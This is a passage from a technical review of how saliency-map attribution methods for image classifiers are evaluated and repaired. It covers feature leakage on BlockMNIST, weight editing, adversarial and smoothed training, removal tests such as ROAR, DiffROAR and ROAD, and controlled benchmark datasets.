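the length of the average logit gradient, weighted by the class probabilities pᵢ. But subtracting log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) from every logit makes this quantity zero everywhere and leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. A sufficiently flexible network could satisfy the penalty this way without changing a single decision. The trained network did change its decisions, since its clean accuracy fell by six points and its resistance to attack rose. How much of the lower leakage score comes from those changes, and how much from a shift shared by all the logits, is unknown. Computing the score from differences between logits would settle it.

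On these figures, PGD training is the better choice because it achieves nearly the same leakage score as the special penalty and keeps almost all of the accuracy.

### Editing the weights of a trained network

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed editing an existing network instead. Their method treats a convolutional layer as a memory that multiplies incoming features k by a weight matrix W to produce outgoing features v.

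The edit needs one image with the unwanted artifact and one cleansed copy. Let k\* be the features that enter the layer for the image with the artifact, and v\* the features that leave the layer for the cleansed copy. The method changes the weights to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

and chooses the vector Λ so that k\* now produces something close to v\*. The matrix C summarises the features that the layer normally receives, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that other images use. The added matrix is the product of two vectors, so it has rank one.

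The static version edits only the final convolutional layer. The dynamic version picks the layer that seems most responsible for the difference between the two images, edits it, checks the accuracy, and repeats until the difference is small enough or the accuracy has fallen too far. On BlockMNIST, with the 2024 leakage score, the results were:

| Network | Cleansed images used | Accuracy | Leakage score |
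|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | none | 99.17% | 3.597 |
| Fine-tuned | 20 | 98.67% | 2.929 |
| Static edit | 1 | 98.97% | 2.655 |
| Dynamic edit | 1 | 99.03% | 2.417 |

The dynamic edit lowers the score by 33% and accuracy by 0.14 percentage points. It uses a single pair of images, and its result is close to what PGD training achieved.

It is less clear what the edit repairs. Yang and colleagues describe feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on the null patch, and the edit trains the network to treat the patch as if it were absent. But in Shah and colleagues' zeroing test, removing the patch left almost every prediction unchanged. If the two groups' networks are alike, the edit removes a dependence that hardly ever affects the predicted class.

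The edit probably still removes some effect on the logits, since the dynamic procedure edits the network only while the outputs for the two images differ by more than a threshold. But training the network to ignore the patch does not necessarily make it less sensitive to a digit in the same place, and a score that excludes black pixels could easily miss the remaining sensitivity. Plain gradient maps of the edited network, along with the logits before and after blanking the patch, would show which dependence the edit removed.

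### Smoothing, decorrelation and finer labels

Other repairs are meant to make maps cleaner in general. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. After the network's first block of layers, they blur each feature map with a Gaussian filter, use a learned layer to mix the blurred maps, and add the result back to the originals. They do this to reduce abrupt changes inside the network that make the gradient fluctuate.

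One study compared standard, adversarial and smoothed adversarial training on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training concentrated the plain gradient on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total, from 0.49 to 0.68. But it also made the maps less stable relative to the network's outputs, meaning that small changes in the logits went with larger changes in the map. On Fashion MNIST, this instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and smoothing reduced it to 11.77. Smoothing reversed part of this increase in instability on all three datasets, though standard training remained the most stable by this measure.

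None of these measures can detect leakage. A map can be sparse and stable while highlighting the wrong half of the image, and nobody knows which pixels a correct map should highlight in a photograph of a shirt. The filter also acts over short distances, so there is no obvious reason it would stop a digit detector from responding in two blocks 28 pixels apart. Any benefit on BlockMNIST would more likely come from the adversarial training.

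*SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) attributes noisy maps to correlated features inside the network, which spread the gradient over redundant directions. The method transforms groups of 64 features so that they are uncorrelated, and adds two terms to the loss. One penalises any remaining correlation, and the other penalises changes in the network's prediction when the 25% of pixels with the smallest gradients are blanked.

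Combining decorrelation with masking slightly improved accuracy, unlike adversarial training. ResNet18 accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.5% to 96.2% on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. Decorrelation alone reached only 81.4% on CIFAR-10, so the gain depends on using the two together.

Correlated features are a different problem from averaging. If a layer's only feature is the sum of coordinates 1 to 5 in the block data, it has no other feature to correlate with, but its gradient still covers all five coordinates. Decorrelation could remove leakage only if it also pushed the network towards separate detectors. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested it on ordinary image collections, where it is hard to tell whether this happens.

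Finer labels address averaging more directly, because a neuron has nothing to average when a class has only one cluster. Li and colleagues tested finer labels but measured only robustness, so the effect on saliency maps is untested.

The obvious finer labels for BlockMNIST are 0 on top, 0 below, 1 on top and 1 below. But a null patch at the bottom then indicates that the digit is on top, so it carries information about the label, and a map that highlights it may be right. The fairer map would show the difference between the logits for "1 on top" and "0 on top", where evidence about position can cancel. Finer labels also require somebody to know in advance which variations matter and to label them, which is easy for two blocks and much harder for photographs.

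### What the repairs cost

Adversarial training barely reduces accuracy on BlockMNIST, but it reduces accuracy substantially on harder images. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Adding the smoothing step lowered ImageNette accuracy further, to 66.6%. That is about nine times the original error rate, an increase few hospitals would accept in exchange for a cleaner saliency map.

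Even when a repair does not reduce accuracy, the new saliency maps explain a different network. If a patient asks why a classifier flagged an X-ray last month, a map from its adversarially trained replacement does not explain that decision, because the two networks may use different parts of the image even if they agree on the diagnosis. Rank-one editing stays closest to the original network, but it is also meant to change how the network responds to the artifact. These methods suit a developer who has yet to deploy a model and can choose one whose gradients are easier to read, but they are of little use to an auditor who has to examine an existing model.

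Training can also make a map look right without making it more informative. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated their trust in the model's classification on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.02 for standard networks and 3.14 for smoothed adversarial ones, whose maps looked cleaner. Yet the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images from both datasets in the study.

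*SaliencyDecor* uses the map during training. Its masking term teaches the network to ignore pixels with small gradients, which can make the map more accurate by changing the network to match it. That is a legitimate aim, but the main numerical evidence is that accuracy on MNIST falls faster when Karkehabadi and colleagues remove the pixels that the map ranks highest. A network that is sensitive to any missing pixels would show the same pattern, so the test needs a comparison with removing random or low-ranked pixels.

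Penalizing only the logit gradient is even riskier, because a network can reduce the penalty by adding the same function to every logit. Developers who train for clean maps should therefore test the finished network with a method that the training did not target, such as blanking whole regions and measuring the change in class probabilities.

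## Do the highlighted pixels matter on ordinary image datasets?

On photographs, too, researchers usually check saliency maps by blanking pixels and measuring the effect. The check is harder than on BlockMNIST because a photograph has no null block and nobody knows which pixels the network uses. Masked photographs also look unlike anything in the training data, so a network may misclassify them for that reason, whatever the missing pixels contained.

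*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour cut a ResNet-50 network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from lost information.

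### Removing pixels and retraining

This observation led to ROAR (remove and retrain), a test that the NeurIPS conference published in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images, and average over five such networks.

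A larger fall in accuracy means the method found pixels with more information about the label. Hooker and colleagues added two controls, a random ranking and a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the network. They ran the test on ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes).

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge filter.

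This result, which people often cite against gradient maps, probably concerns signed gradients. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking the pixels, the ranking did slightly better than a random one. Squaring removes the sign and keeps the order of the magnitudes, so it should have made little difference if the first ranking had already used magnitudes. Assumption (A) is about magnitudes, so the squared result is the relevant one, though it is still weak for a method that has access to the trained network.

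SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than random.

### What does a retrained network reveal about the original?

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, which may use different pixels from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with a small artificial dataset, but the same dataset shows what the test leaves out. Each example has 16 features:

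x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends only on whether the signal z is positive. The vector a is nonzero only for the first four features, so only they carry the signal. The noise η is much stronger than the signal and affects all 16 features in fixed proportions given by d. The term ε adds a little more noise.

Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. Retrained models lost no accuracy until removal reached the informative features, at 75%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking.

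But the original model uses the 12 uninformative features. They contain the same noise as the informative ones, so subtracting them cancels the noise and leaves the signal. If ε is independent for each feature, the best linear weights are proportional to a − c·d for some constant c, and these weights are generally nonzero for all 16 features. The 12 features are suppressor variables, like the corner pixel in the stroke-and-corner classifier. A retrained model can still work without them because the four informative features can cancel the noise among themselves.

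Both tests therefore gave correct results, but the one without retraining was about the model and the one with retraining was about the data. ROAR measures how well a new network can predict the label from the remaining pixels. This makes it a suitable test of the version of assumption (A) about discriminative features, but not of the version about relevance to the model's prediction.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of retraining tests, including their own. They reply, citing several studies, that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. However, a network trained on masked images learns from different data, so it may not learn similar features, an uncertainty that BlockMNIST avoids.

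### DiffROAR

Assumption (A) compares high-ranked pixels with low-ranked ones, so Shah and colleagues changed the test to make that comparison directly. For a share k of the pixels,

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on only the top-ranked k − accuracy after retraining on only the bottom-ranked k.

Shah and colleagues set all other pixels to zero. They rank each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and k = 20% keeps 614 of them. If a network retrained on the top 614 values reaches 62% accuracy and one retrained on the bottom 614 reaches 67%, DiffROAR is 62 − 67 = −5 percentage points.

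A positive score means that the top-ranked pixels predict the label better than the bottom-ranked ones, as assumption (A) requires, and a negative score means the opposite. A random ranking scores zero on average. Every ranking scores zero at k = 100%, where both networks train on complete images. Above 50% the two sets of pixels overlap, and at 80% they share three-quarters of their pixels, so large scores become harder to reach.

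Keeping the bottom 20% is the same as removing the top 80%, so the second accuracy in the formula is an ordinary ROAR result with a different fill colour. The first accuracy corresponds to a keep-and-retrain test that Hooker and colleagues ran as a supplement, in which most methods scored about the same. Differences in DiffROAR between methods may therefore come mainly from the bottom-ranked pixels.

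### The 2021 results

Shah and colleagues computed DiffROAR on four datasets, varying k from 5% to 100% and retraining five times for each score. They compared the gradient rankings with random rankings and with rankings from the gradients of linear models, which order the pixels the same way in every image.

| Dataset | Network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | Positive at every k below 100% | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
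| Fashion MNIST | MLP | No better than random at most values of k | Positive at every k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. On all four datasets, a larger perturbation budget in adversarial training gave higher scores. The largest gap that Shah and colleagues mention comes from a robust SVHN network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. At k = 5%, accuracy was about 40 points higher with the network's top-ranked pixels than with its bottom-ranked pixels.

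The standard networks' results vary too much for a single verdict. The SVHN network satisfies assumption (A) in this test, and the two ResNets violate it. The cause of the difference is unclear, because both the dataset and the architecture changed. Three other convolutional architectures gave these approximate scores at k = 20%:

| Architecture | Standard | Robust (ℓ∞ budget 6/255) |
|---|---|---|
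| DenseNet121 | −5 | 15 |
| InceptionV3 | 2 | 15 |
| VGG11 | 1 | 15 |

Two of the three standard networks score slightly above zero, so not all convolutional networks have negative scores. The advantage of robust networks is much more consistent. On CIFAR-10, it remained when Shah and colleagues changed the retraining procedure by lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, turning off weight decay and turning off momentum.

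### Can redundancy or leakage explain the low scores?

A DiffROAR score near zero does not always mean the ranking is bad. Shah and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. Any single feature is then enough to predict the label, so the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features work equally well and DiffROAR is zero for every ranking.

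Photographs have some of this redundancy, since accuracy was still 63.53% with a random tenth of the pixels. Hooker and colleagues deal with it by testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. The robust networks' DiffROAR scores are well above zero on the same four datasets, so the pixels there are not all interchangeable. Redundancy also pulls scores towards zero, so it cannot by itself make them negative.

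Shah and colleagues suggest feature leakage as a reason why standard gradients violate assumption (A), but they do not calculate the DiffROAR score it would produce. We can calculate it for the ten-coordinate block data, where the standard network's map is equally bright on coordinates 1 to 5 and dark on coordinates 6 to 10.

Setting k to 10% keeps one coordinate. The top-ranked coordinate is a random choice among the first five, so it holds the signal in a fifth of the images. A network retrained on it classifies those images correctly and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The bottom-ranked coordinate never holds the signal, so a network retrained on that one is 50% accurate. DiffROAR is therefore +10 points, compared with +50 for a map that picks out the signal.

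At k = 50%, the leaky map keeps all five relevant coordinates and scores +50, the same as the correct map. DiffROAR can therefore miss leakage when k is large. When it does detect leakage in this dataset, the score is too low but still positive. Something else must push the ResNets' scores below zero, unless leakage works differently in photographs than in the block data.

### Loss gradients, signed gradients and no retraining

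Using loss gradients made little difference to the results. These gradients do not change when the same function is added to every logit. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, standard ResNets scored below zero when k was under 30%, and robust ResNets scored above zero at every k below 100%.

The appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper gives contradictory accounts of the results for signed gradients. According to the appendix's introduction, signed gradients violate assumption (A) for both standard and robust models. But according to its results section, robust Fashion MNIST networks had positive scores at every k below 100%, and robust ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 did better than standard ones. The results section is more likely to be right, since it describes the actual curves.

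That section also reports that signed gradients did better than magnitudes for the standard ResNet18 when k was below 50%, whereas Hooker and colleagues found that removing the sign helps. Shah and colleagues multiply each gradient by the sign of the pixel value, so the two rankings are not quite the same, but the conflict is a reason not to treat either result as general.

Shah and colleagues also ran DiffROAR without retraining, by giving masked images to the original networks. Standard ResNets still violated assumption (A) and robust ones still satisfied it, but standard MLPs now satisfied it too. They attribute this inconsistency to the difference between masked images and the images the networks were trained on, which is greatest when k is small.

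Alternatively, the two tests may disagree because they measure different things. A standard MLP's gradient might correctly rank the pixels that this MLP uses, while a new MLP learns to classify the images from other pixels. The artificial dataset with 16 features shows that this can happen, but we cannot tell from the published results whether it did here.

### Does the outline of the mask reveal the class?

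Retraining creates its own problem because the new network can learn from the shape of the masked area. If the label is whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution method ranks the object's pixels highest, and ROAR removes them. The retrained network can then read the label from the position of the masked area, so its accuracy stays high and the method gets a bad score.

This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The effect is mask-shape leakage, which is unrelated to the feature leakage in BlockMNIST. Rong and colleagues analyse it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For the class C, the mask M and the masked image x′,

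I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how well a retrained network can perform. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add to the masked image. If the removed pixels are easy to spot, the mask can be recovered from the masked image, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information counts toward the left side.

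Rong and colleagues found that the effect can be very large. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. A small network could also identify the removed pixels almost perfectly when they were all filled with the same colour. These masks came from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and variants of both, so the size of the effect for plain gradients is unknown.

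Mask-shape leakage could inflate the DiffROAR scores of robust networks. Suppose a robust network's top-ranked pixels form the shape of a horse. A retrained network might recognise the horse from that shape even if the pixel values were useless. The bottom-ranked pixels would more likely be bits of background, with a less revealing outline. The leak would then raise accuracy on the top-ranked pixels more than accuracy on the bottom-ranked ones.

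Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with random Gaussian noise in place of zeros, and report that the results did not change. They argue that the fill cannot matter because every image gets the same treatment. This check does not answer the objection, because a network could probably learn to locate the noise, much as it locates zeros. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so independent noise stands out from the rest of the image.

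One of their more helpful results is that robust ResNets still had positive scores at k = 50% with loss gradients. At 50%, the top-ranked and bottom-ranked halves are exact complements, so both masks have the same outline and carry the same information about the class. If the filled pixels are equally easy to spot in both cases, any difference in accuracy should come from the pixel values. This argument is approximate because mutual information only bounds accuracy.

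The runs without retraining also count against the objection. In those runs, the ResNets showed the same contrast between standard and robust training, even though the original network never trained on masked images and so could not have learned from them which outlines go with which classes. It might still recognise a clear silhouette. Mask-shape leakage may therefore exaggerate the robust networks' scores at small k, but it is unlikely to explain their whole advantage.

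### Hiding the outline

Rong and colleagues propose a fill that is harder to spot. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting direct neighbours by 1/6 and diagonal ones by 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the unknown values together. They add a little noise so a network cannot detect the exact averages.

The new fill made the results much more consistent. A good attribution method should do well whether the experimenter removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the rankings of eight attribution methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad came first in one order and last in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. This matters for DiffROAR because it combines the same two orders and uses a fixed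 fill.

The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining from their test, ROAD (remove and debias), which takes less than 1% of the time ROAR takes.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak differently, by using masks that are independent of both the image and its label. These masks contain no information about the class, so there is no need to hide them when filling in the masked pixels.

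Label leakage, the subject of *Don't be fooled* (2023), occurs in explanation methods, while mask-shape leakage occurs in the tests that score them. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a closely related case that Jethani and colleagues identified in 2021. One network selects features, and a second, trained jointly with the first, predicts the label from the selection. The selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of features, for instance by always showing the first pixel for cats and the second for dogs. The predictor then infers the label from which pixel is shown, even if the pixel itself is uninformative.

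The code can also be subtler, as when feature 1 determines whether the label depends on feature 2 or feature 3. If the label depends on feature 2, the selector can show only that feature, which reveals what feature 1 must have been but leaves feature 1 out of the explanation. Plain gradients involve no selector, so training does not reward their maps for carrying such a code. Their masks can still reveal the class, because the network computes each map from the complete image and for the class it predicts.

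### Why do blurred maps score better?

Removal tests still have some problems when the outline is hidden. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps, including squared input gradients, before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, by the data processing inequality, yet it generally improved ROAR scores on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. It also improved ROAD scores, so ROAD's fill does not remove the effect.

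*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found something similar. On CIFAR-10, its attribution method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. After smoothing, the method did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Song and colleagues take this as evidence that ROAR rewards less informative maps. That does not quite follow, because if a map consists of the correct scores plus independent noise at each pixel, blurring can bring the pixel ranking closer to the correct one without adding information. An improved score after blurring might then reflect a more accurate ranking.

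Their comparison of two random masks is harder to dismiss. One mask removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither depends on the network or the image, so a fair test should rate them equally. With the largest share of pixels removed, retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy on CUB-200 with the scattered mask, but only 5.3% with the rectangular one. A network can often infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole.

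Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. This clumping alone may also explain some of the two methods' advantage over the random ranking, which scatters its pixels too.

In DiffROAR, clumping affects both accuracies. If the top-ranked pixels form a clump, the network trained on them gets a detailed view of one region and nothing else, which tends to lower the score. A clump of bottom-ranked pixels tends to raise it. The two effects cancel only if both sets clump to the same degree. A standard ResNet with clumped top-ranked pixels and scattered bottom-ranked ones could get a negative score for this reason, even if its ranking were no worse than random. Shah and colleagues do not report how clumped the pixels were, so their results cannot rule this out.

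### Gradient methods under ROAD in 2026

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used ROAD to compare ten attribution methods on ImageNet. Its summary score is the result of removing the least relevant pixels first minus the result of removing the most relevant first. This score has the same form as DiffROAR but doesn't involve retraining.

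| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.108 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.310 |

Gradient times input had the lowest score of the ten on ResNet18 and InceptionV3, and the second lowest on VGG16. Its scores were still positive, so on average its top-ranked pixels mattered more to these networks than its bottom-ranked ones. By contrast, the standard ResNets in 2021 had negative DiffROAR scores, both with and without retraining.

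The comparison does not overturn the 2021 results, because Kim and colleagues did not test the plain gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input changes the pixel ranking, and the datasets and fill also differ. The large lead of their own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, also calls for some caution. The method builds up the image from coarse structure to fine detail, which produces smoother maps, and these may score better on ROAD because they are smooth. In a separate check without pixel removal, the method's highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object more often than any other method's did. That check measures how well the maps locate objects and doesn't show which pixels the network used.

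## Do other datasets with known answers give the same verdict?

Results on other controlled datasets only partly match those on BlockMNIST. On two datasets, plain gradients also spread well beyond the relevant part of the image. But on one benchmark they were among the methods least likely to highlight irrelevant objects, and on another they were nearly perfect. Much of the difference comes from how researchers built the images and which pixels they counted as correct.

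The designs differ in whether the signal changes position between images, what the null region contains, and how the designer knows the model uses the signal. In BlockMNIST, the digit can appear in either of two blocks, and the null block holds a fixed patch. The networks' accuracy and the zeroing check are the evidence that they use the digit.

### How do designers know what the model uses?

High accuracy is weak evidence that a network uses every clue in an image. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a synthetic dataset with informative objects in the centre and at the edge of each image. A network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A saliency map that left the centre dark would have been correct, but a benchmark that counted both objects as relevant would have given it a lower score. *AttributionLab* therefore recommends designing the network as well as the data, but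 notes that tests on designed networks alone might be biased.

In 2020, Harshay Shah and other researchers joined digit blocks to other images to study which of two signals a network learns. The images resemble BlockMNIST's, but neither half is a null block, so a map that highlights one half or both could be correct, depending on what the network learned. BlockMNIST has only one signal, so it can be used to test whether a map is correct.

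In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed competing clues by relabelling photographs of two bird species. They kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the new labels are random, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them. They then altered every image in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark, dimming the centre or blurring the periphery. A network that ignores the alteration would be right only about half the time, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it.

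Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, drew white objects at random places on black images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains A, B or no letter, with or without a large box and with or without a small box, which gives 12 combinations. A rule such as "class 1 if the large box is present" assigns the labels. They checked the trained network's accuracy on new images of every combination. This is a better check than zeroing a BlockMNIST block, because the training data also include images without a given object.

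Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each of ten object types appears equally often in each of ten scene types, so the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object network's fell to 9.7%, about chance.

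### What happens when the signal can be anywhere?

The letter-and-box images are the closest of these to BlockMNIST. In the two simplest tasks, the class depends only on the letter or only on the large box. Kim and colleagues measured what share of a map's total attribution fell on the relevant object, and counted more than half as a success. The plain gradient averaged less than half in these tasks, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP usually scored more than half.

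Feature leakage could cause the gradient's failure. The large box covers 100 of the image's 4,096 pixels, so if a network were equally sensitive to a box in every possible position, its gradient would spread over the whole image and only about 2.4% of it would fall on the actual box. However, noise spread over the image would give the same score. BlockMNIST-Top separates these two explanations by keeping the digit in a fixed position, but the letter-and-box tasks have no such control.

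The black background also helps methods that multiply by the pixel value. If black is coded as zero, these methods give the background no attribution, so all of it falls on the objects. Even so, they put less of their attribution on the relevant object when an irrelevant one was also present. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method put far less than half of its attribution on the relevant object in its worst combination of objects, even in the simple tasks.

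Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of adversarial training that Shah and colleagues had reported. In the simple tasks, robust networks' plain gradients overlapped the relevant object better than standard networks' did. But all methods did worse on tasks whose rules combine objects, even with robust networks. In one such task, the large box decides the class if the small box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise.

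The scoring may explain some of that drop. Under this rule, an image with only the small box belongs to class 0 because the large box is missing. Kim and colleagues count only the small box as relevant in such an image. But drawing a large box anywhere would change the class, so a map that was bright in the empty areas would partly reflect how the network decides.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found a similar spread on real photographs. They put four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence on their own. They measured how much of a class's positive attribution fell in its own cell. For gradient-based maps of the input pixels, positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the cell as inside it.

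The networks in this test compute a score for each class at every position and average the scores to get the logit:

f_dog(x) = the average over positions p of s_dog(p)

The gradient of the "dog" logit in a cell that holds a teapot therefore shows which changes to that cell would alter the dog score. The averaging network on the block data is similarly sensitive to a signal in every relevant coordinate, including the empty ones.

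Some of the attribution outside the cell is correct. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the dog at the lower right affected the logit for the breed at the upper left, so a map that highlighted both dogs was faithful to the network even though the test penalised it.

Rao and colleagues also smoothed the maps with a wide Gaussian filter, and on VGG11 this made Integrated Gradients and gradient times input much better at finding the right cell. In the smoothed maps, positive values were concentrated in the right cell and negative values outside it. The unsmoothed maps therefore contained information about the right cell in the balance between positive and negative values, which a map of magnitudes discards. Smoothing did not help gradient times input on ResNet18, and Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a layer that recentres the values inside the network.

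### Why did the pasted objects favour the plain gradient?

Yang and Kim's results were more favourable to plain gradients. For each image, they compared the scene network's attribution to a region containing a pasted object with its attribution to the same region containing the original scenery. The attribution should be lower with the object there, since the object is less useful for naming the scene. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this comparison more often than the other methods. Shah and colleagues cite the study as evidence that several popular methods produce more false positives than the plain gradient.

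The comparison counts any decrease, however small. A map could dim by 5% when a dog replaces part of a bedroom, pass the test, and still highlight the dog brightly. The plain gradient does seem to change little on Yang and Kim's other measure, which subtracts the attribution objects receive in the scene network from the attribution they receive in the object network. The difference was large for Grad-CAM and small for the plain gradient.

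In a further test, they modified the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it to an image barely changed any of the network's logits. For every method except plain gradients and Grad-CAM, adding the dog changed the attribution of its region by more than 10% in over 80% of images. But a map can do well on this test by staying the same whatever the region contains. The averaging network from the block data has the same gradient at every image, so its gradient map would pass perfectly despite the leakage.

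Yang and Kim's maps also keep only positive values, while assumption (A) concerns magnitudes. So their results show that the plain gradient is less affected by a new object than most other methods, but not that its brightest pixels are the relevant ones.

### Can an empty place be the right answer?

Benchmarks differ in whether they count a region as correct when the signal could have appeared there but didn't. If images of one class have a watermark along the top edge and images of the other have one along the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the bare top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that an alteration could have changed as correct, whether or not the image has that alteration.

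Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) do the same in some of the *XAI-TRIS* tasks. They place a T-shaped figure near the top left for one class and an L-shaped figure near the bottom right for the other, both on a noisy background. The absence of the T identifies the class as well as the presence of the L does, so both places count as relevant in every image.

The reason for this rule does not apply to BlockMNIST, because a block without a digit shows only where the digit is, not which digit it is. Shah and colleagues are therefore right to count that block as null. If the rule were applied anyway, both blocks would count as relevant, and the standard networks' maps would pass.

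The rule also prevents Zhou and colleagues' benchmark from detecting some leakage. Their watermark appears at a random place inside a rectangle, and the whole rectangle counts as correct, so a map that highlighted all the places where other images have a watermark would get a perfect score.

Even with this generous scoring, none of the five methods tested, including the plain gradient, consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about why a network assigned an image to the class without watermarks.

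Zhou and colleagues also varied r to make the original photographs more informative. For a perfect network, the alteration's share of the credit should be at least 1.5 − r, as measured by the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors. At r = 0.7, this is 80%. The plain gradient followed the predicted range for images with a watermark, but not for images without one or for the other kinds of alteration.

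Feature leakage cannot explain attribution outside the altered region, because no image in the dataset has a signal there. This result differs from BlockMNIST-Top, where standard networks' maps were dark on the half that never held a digit. The difference may arise because backgrounds vary between photographs, while the non-digit patch in BlockMNIST is always the same.

### What if a region cannot affect the output?

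Rao and colleagues built a second version of their grid test in which they knew exactly what could affect each logit. They passed the four photographs through the network separately and gave each its own classifier. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes the same construction, which is equivalent to setting the weights between a classifier and the other cells to zero.

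Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect here because a logit's derivative with respect to a pixel is zero if the pixel cannot affect that logit. Grad-CAM did worse because it averages gradients over the whole grid before using them to weight the feature maps. When two cells held photographs of the same class, it highlighted both, although only one was connected to the logit.

The gradient's near-perfect result does not contradict BlockMNIST, whose networks are connected to both blocks.

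### Suppressor variables

A model can also make real use of an input that says nothing about the label. Let s be +1 or −1 and let it determine the label. Let n be random noise, independent of s, with a standard deviation of 2. The model sees two inputs:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

A classifier that uses only x₂ is right half the time, no better than chance. One that uses only the sign of x₁ is right about 69% of the time, because the noise often outweighs the signal. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so the linear rule f = x₁ − x₂ is always right. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable, like the corner pixel in the stroke-and-corner classifier.

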